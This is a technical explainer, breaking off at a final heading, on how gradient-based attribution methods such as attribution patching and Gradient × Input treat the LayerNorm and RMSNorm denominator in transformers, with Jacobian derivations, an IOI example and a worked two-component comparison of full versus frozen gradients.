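# How gradient attribution in transformers handles the LayerNorm denominator

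## LayerNorm, patching and the scores that gradients estimate

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a given output. They score each part by multiplying a change in its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In transformers, the gradient passes through LayerNorm, which divides each activation vector by its own size. When one part adds a large vector to the sum that LayerNorm normalizes, the divisor usually grows and the contribution of every other part shrinks. The scores therefore depend on how one chooses to treat the divisor when taking the gradient.

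### The residual stream and its normalizations

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers alternate between attention, which moves information from one position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately. An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel, and because its output is the sum of theirs, each head counts as a component of its own. After the last layer, the stream at a given position is

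$$r = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_K,$$

where $c_0$ is the embedding and every other term is the output of one head or one MLP. A final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, turns $r$ into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

If the unembedding acted on $r$ directly, each component's contribution to a logit would be a separate term in a sum. But GPT-2 and most later models normalize a copy of the stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding, leaving the stream itself unnormalized. GPT-2 small, with its 12 layers, has 25 of these normalizations at every position. The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) call this layout pre-norm and distinguish it from post-norm, where normalization follows each addition to the stream. Some models also normalize a component's output before adding it to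 the stream, which introduces another division.

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm (LN) computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and bias, and $\epsilon$, about $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the denominator. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which leaves the mean alone:

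$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}.$$

RMSNorm omits LayerNorm's mean subtraction, based on the hypothesis that this step is unnecessary and that LayerNorm works because it cancels any rescaling of its input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use RMSNorm. LayerNorm and RMSNorm pose nearly the same problem for attribution, since both divide by a number that depends on the whole vector.

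A four-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose only one component writes to the stream, and it contributes $p=(2,2,-2,-2)$. The mean is 0, the denominator is 2 (ignoring $\epsilon$) and the normalized vector is $(1,1,-1,-1)$. If a second component adds $q=(1.5,-1.5,1.5,-1.5)$, the denominator rises to 2.5, and the part of the normalized vector that comes from $p$ shrinks to $(0.8,0.8,-0.8,-0.8)$. The second component reduces the first one's contribution by a fifth, even though $q$ is orthogonal to $p$.

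### What folds into the weights and what does not

Most of LayerNorm is harmless for interpretation, because one can move it into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing what the model computes. Take the gain and bias. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ always follows the normalization, and with $\hat x$ for the centred and divided vector,

$$W(\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta)+b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\hat x+(W\beta+b).$$

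The right-hand side is again a linear layer, with new weights and a new bias, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have disappeared as separate objects.

Subtracting the mean is also linear. It multiplies $x$ by the fixed matrix $I-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. This deletes one direction out of $d$. Every layer takes its input through a LayerNorm, so no layer receives that direction, and we can remove it earlier by centring the weights that produce the components' outputs. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, does this and also folds the gain and bias. For RMSNorm models, its documentation says to switch off bias folding and the centring that goes with it, since RMSNorm has no bias and does not discard the mean.

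LayerNorm and RMSNorm are equivalent when the stream has mean zero, as Zhang and Sennrich noted. Two papers use this equivalence to save computation. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) constructs equivalents of pre-norm transformers, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) replaces LayerNorm exactly with RMSNorm wherever a linear layer comes directly before it.

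The division cannot be folded into a fixed matrix. Suppose some matrix $M$ satisfied $Mx=x/\sigma(x)$ for every centred $x$. Doubling $x$ would double the left side but leave the right side unchanged (again ignoring $\epsilon$), so no such matrix exists. Batch normalization can be folded because at inference it divides by a stored estimate that is the same for every input, whereas LayerNorm computes its denominator from each vector.

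Elhage and colleagues suggest treating the denominator as a variable weight on all the paths that pass through a given normalization. This works because the denominator is a scalar, so it commutes with the other linear operations along a path through the model. They acknowledge that paths through different sets of layers are then no longer easy to compare. The denominator also makes it harder to study components one at a time. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out that each component affects almost every component downstream of it through the denominator.

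### Activation patching

To find out what a component does on a particular input, researchers replace its activation with a different one, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the output changes. This is called activation patching when the replacement comes from a run on another prompt.

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small. They explained the model's behaviour on it with 26 attention heads in 7 classes. An IOI prompt contains two names, repeats one of them and breaks off where the other should follow. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair:

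- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary".
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", with the answer "John".

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of such prompts correctly. The task is convenient for this kind of work because the model usually but not always solves it, the answer is one token, and researchers can freely vary the template.

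The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities and is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. It also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the output of components that predict that some name comes next, but it does not cancel a bias towards one name. Nanda found that the folded LayerNorm bias alone raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total difference of 3. Averaging over prompt pairs with the names exchanged removes that offset.

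Write $a$ for the component's activation on the prompt under study, $a'$ for its activation on the other prompt, and $f(a)$ for the metric as a function of this one activation, with the prompt fixed and everything downstream computed from $a$. The effect of the patch is

$$E = f(a')-f(a).$$

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) runs the clean prompt and inserts the corrupted activation, whereas Nanda mostly inserts clean activations into the corrupted run. The direction matters when a model has redundant parts. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, inserting one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer. Inserting one head's corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head is still intact.

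Activation patching takes a lot of compute because every component at every position needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one might want to patch in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

### From patching to gradients

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate. A Taylor expansion of $f$ around the original activation gives

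$$f(a') = f(a)+(a'-a)^\top\nabla f(a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a)+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Dropping everything after the linear term and subtracting $f(a)$ leaves the attribution score:

$$\hat E = (a'-a)^\top\nabla f(a).$$

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component. One backward pass from the metric gives $\nabla f(a)$ for every component, because backpropagation computes the gradients at all intermediate activations. Each score then takes a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, or about 30,000 times less compute, since a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes.

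Linearity also means that scores add. The score of an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores for heads in different layers do not add this way, because the later head's activation already depends on the earlier one's.

The estimate omits everything in the dropped terms. Nanda reports that it works for small activations, such as head outputs, but fails for large ones, such as an entire residual stream. He and Kramár et al. therefore recommend using it as a filter, ranking components by estimated effect and then running true activation patching on those at the top of the list. A false positive then takes one extra forward pass to check, whereas a false negative may never be discovered. The choice of metric can cause many false negatives at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated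 Circuit Discovery* (2023) warns against using the KL divergence from the unmodified model's output distribution. Before any intervention, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and so is every score.

That paper is also the source of edge attribution patching, which scores connections between components. An edge runs from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ that takes $u$'s output as part of its input. Its score is

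$$\hat E_{u\to v} = (u'-u)^\top\,\nabla_{\mathrm{in}(v)} f,$$

the change in $u$'s output times the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input alone. To extract a circuit, one sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, which makes exhaustive patching of edges even less affordable than patching of components. The normalization in front of $v$ enters every edge score, as the gradient has to pass back through it to reach the residual stream. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), later work by Hanna and colleagues builds integrated gradients into the method to make the resulting circuits more faithful. Integrated gradients average the gradient over points between the two activations instead of taking it at one end.

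### Comparing with zero

Gradient × Input dispenses with the second prompt. The score is the activation times its own gradient, $a^\top\nabla f(a)$. Setting $a'=0$ in the Taylor expansion shows what that means:

$$f(a)-f(0)\approx a^\top\nabla f(a).$$

It is a linear estimate of how much the metric would drop if one deleted the component's output. Nanda applies this idea to attention patterns by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, and describes the result as a linear approximation to a zero ablation. He calls the technique "pretty janky" but likes it because it works on any text without a carefully matched counterpart.

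Replacing a head's output with zero measures something different from replacing it with the head's output on another prompt. The two runs in an IOI pair differ almost only in which name occurs twice, so a patch isolates how the model uses that fact. Zeroing the output also removes whatever the head contributes to recognizing that the sentence calls for a name, or that the text is English, and the score combines all of these effects. The scale of the metric matters too. With a symmetric IOI pair, the logit difference is $-x$ on the corrupted prompt and $x$ on the clean one, so an intervention on the corrupted run that only erased all information about the names would bring it to zero, halfway to the clean value.

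Zero is also an unusual value for an activation. A head's outputs on two similar prompts are often similar in size, so swapping them may barely change the downstream LayerNorm denominators, while deleting a large output usually changes them considerably. Attribution patching can therefore give an accurate estimate for a component even when Gradient × Input poorly estimates the effect of deleting it.

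### What the estimates should match

In ordinary activation patching, the model keeps running after the replacement, and every later normalization recomputes its denominator from the altered stream. The effect $E$ above is therefore a recomputed effect, and researchers usually judge the accuracy of gradient scores against it, whatever those scores assume about the denominator. However, $E$ is not always a good guide to a component's role. When researchers ablate one of the name-mover heads, which supply the answer in the IOI circuit, other heads in GPT-2 small compensate, so the recomputed effect can be small for a head that normally contributes much to the answer.

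The direct effect is narrower. It covers only the influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. Baroni and colleagues compute it by subtracting the component's output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ and normalizing again:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U-\mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U.$$

To compare with another prompt instead of with zero, one replaces $r-c$ with $r-c+c'$. The final denominator is again recomputed, and the toy stream from earlier shows how this can affect the score. Suppose a logit is the dot product of the normalized stream with $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The logit is $8/2.5=3.2$ with both components present and $8/2=4$ without $q$. The direct effect of $q$ is therefore $-0.8$, even though $q$ is orthogonal to the direction that the logit depends on. Direct logit attribution (DLA), a common shortcut that reuses the stored denominator of 2.5, gives $q$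 a score of 0.

The recomputed effect is the sum of the direct effect and the indirect effect that passes through later components. Kramár and colleagues show that separating the two is useful because, when they nearly cancel, a small relative error in the indirect estimate can make the estimated total orders of magnitude smaller than the true total.

The gradient in all these formulas passes back through every normalization between the component and the output, and researchers have treated the denominators in three ways. The full gradient differentiates through the division, so the score includes the first-order change in each denominator. The frozen gradient keeps each denominator's value from the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The third approach fine-tunes the network until fixed numbers can replace all its denominators, which gives an LN-free model with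 no changing denominator to differentiate. Full and frozen gradients use the same model and the same forward pass, so their scores differ only because of the backward pass. An LN-free model is a different network, so its scores apply to the original only to the extent that the two have similar internals.

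## Differentiating through the denominator

By default, automatic differentiation computes the full gradient, including the terms that pass through the denominator. The effect on the attribution scores follows from the Jacobian of the normalization, the matrix of derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry.

### The Jacobian of RMSNorm and LayerNorm

RMSNorm is the simpler case. Its gain can go into the next weight matrix, which leaves only the division. From here on, $r$ stands for the root mean square of the input $x$, and no longer for the final residual stream. The output $y$ has entries

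$$y_i=\frac{x_i}{r},\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k^2+\epsilon}.$$

A small change in $x_j$ affects the output in two ways. It changes the numerator of $y_j$, and it changes the denominator of every entry. The derivative of the denominator is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j}=\frac{1}{2r}\cdot\frac{2x_j}{d}=\frac{x_j}{d\,r}.$$

The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\delta_{ij}}{r}-\frac{x_i}{r^2}\cdot\frac{x_j}{d\,r}=\frac{\delta_{ij}}{r}-\frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^3},$$

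where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. If $\epsilon=0$, then $d\,r^2=\|x\|^2$. With $\hat x=x/\|x\|$ now standing for the unit vector along $x$, the whole matrix is

$$J=\frac{1}{r}\left(I-\hat x\hat x^\top\right).$$

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) derives the exact Jacobian, including the gain and $\epsilon$. The gain multiplies the matrix from the left. When $\epsilon$ is nonzero, changes along $x$ still affect the output, but only $\epsilon/r^2$ as strongly as other changes.

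The factor $1/r$ rescales changes to the input, so a change of fixed size affects the output less when the input vector is longer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that if an earlier operation inflates $x$, the next normalization shrinks any perturbation by the same factor. The same rescaling applies to gradients in the backward pass. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, prove a bound on how much a normalized attention update can stretch a vector, and the bound is inversely proportional to the length of the vector entering the normalization. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, some tokens may carry very large activations because these reduce the gradient that reaches earlier layers.

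The factor $I-\hat x\hat x^\top$ is a projection. Split a change $\Delta$ in the input into a part $\Delta_\parallel$ along $x$ and a part $\Delta_\perp$ orthogonal to it. The projection deletes $\Delta_\parallel$ and keeps $\Delta_\perp$, so

$$J\Delta=\frac{1}{r}\Delta_\perp.$$

RMSNorm without its gain moves every vector $x$ onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so its output depends on the direction of $x$ but not on its length.

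The projection comes entirely from the derivative of the denominator. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) shows this by blocking the gradient through the denominator while leaving the forward pass unchanged, which turns the Jacobian into a multiple of the identity. Full and frozen gradients therefore undergo the same rescaling at each normalization, but only the full gradient is also projected.

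LayerNorm subtracts the mean before dividing. The subtraction is multiplication by $P=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, so the chain rule gives

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I-uu^\top\right)P=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I-uu^\top-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right),$$

where $u$ is the unit vector along the centred input $Px$. The second equality holds because a centred vector is orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$. LayerNorm thus deletes two directions out of $d$. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) derive the same pair of projections for the gradient of a linear function of LayerNorm's output. No layer ever receives the direction $\mathbf 1$, so everything below about RMSNorm also holds for LayerNorm if one reads $x$ as the centred stream.

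### Why the scores cancel

Let $x=\sum_k c_k$ be the stream entering a normalization, and let $g$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the normalized vector $y$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $J^\top g$, and the components' Gradient × Input scores sum to

$$\sum_k c_k^\top J^\top g=(Jx)^\top g=0,$$

because the projection maps $x$ to zero. One can also see this without the matrix. RMSNorm gives the same output for $\alpha x$ as for $x$ whenever $\alpha$ is positive. The derivative of that output with respect to $\alpha$, taken at $\alpha=1$, is $Jx$, and it must be zero because the output does not change. The argument makes no assumption about the rest of the model, so it applies to any metric.

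Writing out the projection for a single component shows where the cancellation comes from:

$$s_k=\frac{c_k^\top g}{r}-\frac{x^\top g}{r}\cdot\frac{x^\top c_k}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Suppose the metric is a linear function of $y$ with no constant term, such as a logit difference after averaging away the bias. Then $x^\top g/r$ is the value of the metric, and $x^\top c_k/\|x\|^2$ is the component's share of the squared length of the stream. These shares sum to one. Each component's score is therefore its contribution at the current denominator, minus its share of the squared length times the metric. When the metric is positive, a component gets a positive score only if its share of the metric exceeds its share of the squared length. For example, a head that contributes 10% of the metric and 10% of the squared length scores zero.

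### A two-component example

Let $d=2$ and $\epsilon=0$, and let the stream be $x=(3,4)$, the sum of the components $A=(3,0)$ and $B=(0,4)$. The metric is the first coordinate of the RMSNorm output. The length of $x$ is 5 and the denominator is $r=5/\sqrt2\approx3.536$, so the output is $(0.849,\,1.131)$ and the metric is 0.849. The unit vector along $x$ is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which gives

$$J=\frac{1}{3.536}\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.1810&-0.1358\\-0.1358&0.1018\end{pmatrix}.$$

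The top row is the gradient of the metric. Multiplying it by each component gives the full-gradient scores:

$$s_A=3\times0.1810=+0.543,\qquad s_B=4\times(-0.1358)=-0.543.$$

The scores for $A$ and $B$ sum to zero. $A$ supplies the whole first coordinate but only 36% of the squared length, so its score is $0.849\times(1-0.36)=0.543$. $B$ adds nothing to the first coordinate and supplies the other 64% of the squared length, so its score is $-0.849\times0.64=-0.543$. $B$'s negative score comes entirely from the denominator. If the denominator were frozen, $A$ would score 0.849 and $B$ would score zero.

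### The cancellation as a failure of conservation

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) treats this cancellation as a defect. The paper works within layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the model's output back layer by layer as "relevance". Under the conservation property, each layer must pass on all the relevance it receives, so that the input scores add up to the output. Gradient × Input fits this scheme if we define the relevance of an activation as $R(x_i)=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and we can then test each type of layer for conservation separately.

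For LayerNorm without its gain and bias, their Proposition 3.2 states

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j).$$

The bracket equals $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance survives. The proof treats LayerNorm's two steps, centring and division, separately. Centring conserves relevance because doubling the input doubles the output. Division loses relevance because doubling the input leaves the output nearly unchanged. Ali and colleagues call the result a relevance collapse. They show that attention heads also violate conservation, but by an amount that varies between inputs, depending on how strongly the attention scores covary with the token vectors. LayerNorm loses nearly all the relevance whenever the variance is large compared with $\epsilon$.

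Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, reach the same result for vision transformers through FullGrad, a method that adds to Gradient × Input the corresponding product for every bias in the network. They ask when these terms reconstruct a function's output exactly. Linear layers, ReLU networks and batch normalization at inference all pass. If two functions pass, however, their quotient does not. The path through the numerator contributes $+f$, the path through the denominator contributes $-f$, and the total is exactly zero (their Proposition 2). Proposition 3 covers LayerNorm, whose denominator does not meet the condition of Proposition 2. In the notation used here, its proof yields

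$$(J_{\mathrm{LN}}\,x)_i=\frac{\epsilon\,(x_i-\mu)}{\sigma^3},$$

which goes to zero with $\epsilon$. Dividing by the output $(x_i-\mu)/\sigma$ leaves $\epsilon/\sigma^2$, and since $\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon$, this is the factor in the conservation equation. The two propositions state one fact, entry by entry in *LibraGrad* and as a gradient-weighted sum in *XAI for Transformers*.

Averaging gradients along a path does not help if the path starts at zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline evaluate the gradient at points $\alpha x$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. These are all rescaled copies of $x$, so the derivative along $x$ nearly vanishes at each one. Mehri and colleagues prove that the sum over any fixed number of steps tends to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The exact integral equals the full difference between the outputs at $x$ and at zero, but almost all of this difference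 arises very close to zero, where the variance is so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. With a variance of 1 at $x$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the output has already reached 98.8% of its final size at $\alpha=0.02$, the first point in the 50-step sum that Mehri and colleagues use. Such a sum recovers only about 3% of the full difference. A path between the activations from two prompts does not normally pass through zero, so the argument does not apply to it.

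The cancellation also holds only across a single normalization. In a pre-norm model, the residual connection carries part of the gradient around each normalization, as Everett notes, whereas in a post-norm model every path goes through the normalizations. The sum is zero at the final normalization of a pre-norm model, because everything in the last stream passes through it to reach the logits. It is also zero over all the edges into one later component, if they are scored against a zero baseline. But it need not be zero for the stream halfway up the model. Doubling that stream leaves the next layer's output unchanged but doubles the stream's contribution to the final sum, relative to what later layers add. Sums over the inputs of an entire network can therefore take almost any value. In a graph transformer that classifies handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found them almost anticorrelated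 with the model's output.

### What attribution patching loses

When the comparison is with another prompt and a component changes by $\Delta$, its score through the normalization is

$$\Delta^\top J^\top g=\frac{1}{r}\,\Delta_\perp^\top g.$$

Only the part of the change along the current stream $x$ drops out of the score. Replacing the entire stream $x$ with $x'$ gives a score of $(x'-x)^\top J^\top g=x'^\top J^\top g$. This is generally nonzero, so the component scores no longer sum to zero.

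How much a patch loses depends on the angle between $\Delta$ and $x$. Nanda argues that the loss is usually small, because two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal unless something correlates them, and most of the residual stream is unrelated to the circuit under study. The squared cosine between a random direction in $d$ dimensions and any fixed vector averages $1/d$, so in GPT-2 small, where $d=768$, a typical cosine is about 0.04.

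A component's output, though, tends to align with the stream more than a random direction would, because the stream contains it. If a component is orthogonal to everything else in the stream, its cosine with the total is its length divided by the length of the stream. In the four-dimensional example of the previous section, $q$ has length 3 and the stream has length 5, so the cosine is 0.6 even though $q$ is orthogonal to the only other component. Gradient × Input uses the whole component, so this overlap affects it in full. In a patch between two similar prompts, whatever the component writes on both drops out of $\Delta$, and what remains is often closer to orthogonal to the stream.

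Dunefsky and Cohan measured how much the projections matter for the gradient itself. Their method takes a linear function of the logits, such as the difference between "she" and "he", and propagates it backward to obtain a feature vector, a direction in activation space that the model uses for the task. They computed these vectors once by differentiating through LayerNorm and once by ignoring it. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.998 for predicting pronouns and 0.999 for both telling C from Python and predicting political parties. They explain this by proving that, for a normally distributed feature vector, the expected angle between the two versions is less than $2\arccos\sqrt{1-1/(d-1)}$, which shrinks as the model's width $d$ grows. The angle for the pronoun vector was larger than this value (0.066 radians against about 0.044), possibly because its path runs through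 several LayerNorms.

Despite these similarities, the full gradient and one that ignores the projection can give very different scores. The part of the gradient that the projection removes is small, but it points along $x$, the direction of the stream itself. A score is the dot product of a gradient with an activation, so a large activation along $x$ can turn a tiny difference in the gradient into a large difference in the score. This is how Gradient × Input at the final normalization can sum to zero when the metric is far from zero. Everett also found the projection negligible by another measure. In residual networks of width 256 with random weights, it accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank of the gradient (roughly, the number of directions in which a gradient can pass through the network), or one direction out of 256. An effect that small matters little for whether a network trains,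 which was her question, but the result doesn't bound the error in an attribution score.

### Arguments for and against the full gradient

The full gradient is the correct derivative of the function the model computes. Activation patching recomputes every denominator after the replacement, so the full gradient must agree with it for small enough changes. In the two-component example, lengthening $A$ by 1%, from $(3,0)$ to $(3.03,0)$, raises the metric by 0.0054, as the full gradient predicts. An estimate that ignored the change in the denominator would be 0.0085, and a smaller change would not reduce its relative error.

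The full gradient also counts suppression through the scale. Removing $B$ would raise the metric, and the full gradient correctly gives $B$ a negative score. The same holds for every later normalization that a component affects, and one backward pass covers them all. Dunefsky and Cohan therefore recommend differentiating through LayerNorm for greatest accuracy, and ignoring it only when a feature vector's direction matters but its length does not.

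Mehri and colleagues consider the negative scores a fault, writing that the standard gradient assigns "counterproductive negative signals" to denominators. Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Dividing up the output among the parts of the input requires scores that add up to the output, so scores that total zero are useless for that. But there is no reason to expect conservation when predicting the effect of an intervention. Deleting $A$ lowers the metric by 0.849 and deleting $B$ raises it by 0.566, so even the exact effects add up neither to the output nor to zero. The propositions about conservation therefore count against using Gradient × Input to divide up an output, but they do not show that the full gradient is a bad estimate of a patch's effect.

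The more serious objection to attribution patching is that it uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a replacement, which is not an infinitesimal change. Ali and colleagues argue that a transformer's gradient reflects the function only locally and so cannot reliably identify what an input contributes. Division by the LayerNorm denominator illustrates the problem. If one component makes up almost the entire residual stream, lengthening it slightly barely changes the normalized vector, so its Gradient × Input score at that normalization is close to zero. Deleting it, however, would leave a completely different vector. A researcher who ranks components by score would discard this one before running the actual patch.

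The full gradient can misestimate the effect of a swap between prompts even when the denominator stays the same. Suppose the second prompt changes the stream from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$. Both have length 5, so the denominator does not change, and the metric rises by 0.283. Freezing the denominator predicts this rise exactly, but the full gradient predicts 0.317. The change $(1,-1)$ points slightly backward along the old stream, so the linear estimate shortens the stream to 4.8, which would raise every normalized coordinate. The part of the change orthogonal to the old stream makes up the lost length, but the gradient omits this second-order effect.

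Nanda's finding that attribution patching fails for whole residual streams is consistent with this objection. On the IOI task, it also failed for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, though not for the outputs of the other layers. He explains that with LayerNorm, the size of a change matters relative to the rest of the stream, which contains little else early in the model. However, the result for the first MLP layer is weaker evidence about the denominator than it looks. Nanda suspects that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding, with a separate value for each token, and a linear estimate of the effect of swapping such values would tend to be inaccurate even in a model without normalization.

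## Treating the denominator as a constant

Freezing the denominator leaves its value in the forward pass unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, which removes the projection from the gradient.

### The implementation

Automatic differentiation libraries provide a stop-gradient operation, which passes a value forward but lets no gradient through on the way back. In PyTorch this operation is `detach()`, and LayerNorm with a frozen denominator (leaving out the gain and bias) takes two lines:

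```python
sigma = (x.var(-1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False) + eps).sqrt()
y = (x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)) / sigma.detach()
```

Without the call to `detach()`, this is ordinary LayerNorm. Both versions return the same `y`, so every activation and logit in the model stays the same. The Jacobian loses its projection and becomes

$$J_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{1}{r}\,I\ \text{ for RMSNorm},\qquad J_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,P\ \text{ for LayerNorm}.$$

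The centring matrix $P$ remains because freezing affects only the division.

The change must apply to every normalization in the model. If one layer keeps its ordinary backward pass, the Gradient × Input scores of its inputs still sum to almost zero, and the model's output does not reveal the mistake. *HiLRP* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, therefore checks the network first and aborts if any normalization that computes statistics from its input still runs in its original form.

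Freezing also makes the backward pass slightly faster. Ali and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds per explanation for ordinary Gradient × Input on a sentiment classifier, and 0.012 seconds after detaching both the denominators and the attention weights.

### How far apart the two scores are

Take a change $\Delta$ in the input of an RMSNorm and a gradient $g$ with respect to its output. The frozen score is $\Delta^\top g/r$, and the full-gradient score is the same expression with $\Delta_\perp$ in place of $\Delta$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the part of the change that points along the stream:

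$$s_{\text{frozen}}-s_{\text{full}}=\frac{1}{r}\,(g\cdot\hat x)(\hat x\cdot\Delta).$$

For LayerNorm, $\sigma$ replaces $r$ and the unit vector along the centred stream replaces $\hat x$.

The formula is easier to interpret when the metric is a linear function of the normalized vector with no constant term. If its value is $m$, then $g\cdot\hat x=r\,m/\|x\|$, and the gap becomes

$$s_{\text{frozen}}-s_{\text{full}}=m\cdot\frac{\hat x\cdot\Delta}{\|x\|}.$$

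To first order, the fraction is the relative change in the stream's length. If a change lengthens the stream by 1%, the frozen score therefore exceeds the full score by 1% of the metric.

The gap is zero if either $\Delta$ or $g$ is orthogonal to the stream. At the final normalization, $g$ is orthogonal to the stream when the logit difference is zero. The gap is large when a long $\Delta$ points along the stream and the metric is far from zero. Suppose a patch in GPT-2 small changes the final stream by a vector a tenth as long as the stream. If the change points in a typical random direction, with a cosine of about 0.04 to the stream, the gap is 0.4% of the metric. If it points straight along the stream, the gap is 10%.

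Under Gradient × Input, $\Delta$ is the whole component $c_k$. The gap is the term that the full gradient subtracts, which equals the component's share of the squared length times the metric $m$. Treating the denominator as a constant removes this term, so the scores at the final normalization sum to $m$ instead of zero.

The two scores can also have opposite signs. The frozen score is the sum of $\Delta_\perp^\top g/r$ and $\Delta_\parallel^\top g/r$, and the full-gradient score is the first term alone. The signs differ when the second term has the opposite sign to the first and a larger magnitude. For example, a head that contributes 5% of a positive metric but 10% of the squared length of the stream has a frozen score of +5% of the metric and a full-gradient score of −5%.

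A component in an early layer reaches the output through many normalizations. Switching these from full to frozen one at a time, starting with the last, splits the total gap into terms of the same form, one per normalization. In each term, $\Delta$ is the first-order change arriving at that normalization, and $g$ is the gradient arriving from above with all later denominators frozen. At a normalization inside the model, $g\cdot\hat x$ is proportional to how much the metric would change if the next layer's input were scaled up slightly. The terms can have different signs, so they may partly cancel or accumulate with depth.

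### The two-component example completed

In the earlier example, the stream was $(3,4)$, the sum of $A=(3,0)$ and $B=(0,4)$. The metric was the first coordinate of the RMSNorm output, 0.849. With the denominator frozen at 3.536, the gradient of the metric is $(0.283,\,0)$, so $A$ scores $3\times0.283=0.849$ and $B$ scores 0.

We can compare these with the exact effect of removing each component, where a positive score means the component raised the metric. Without $A$, the stream is $(0,4)$ and the metric is 0. Without $B$, the stream is $(3,0)$, the denominator falls to 2.121, and the metric rises to 1.414.

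| Component | Full gradient | Frozen denominator | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | +0.543 | +0.849 | +0.849 |
| $B$ | −0.543 | 0 | −0.566 |

The frozen score is exact for $A$ but misses $B$'s suppression entirely. The full gradient gets both signs right and is within 4% of the exact value for $B$, but it underestimates $A$ by 36%.

The result for $A$ is perfect in this example because no other component writes to the first coordinate, so removing $A$ makes the metric zero whatever the denominator is. If a third component also contributed to the metric, removing $A$ would enlarge that contribution, and the frozen score for $A$ would not include this effect.

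### The LN-rule in relevance propagation

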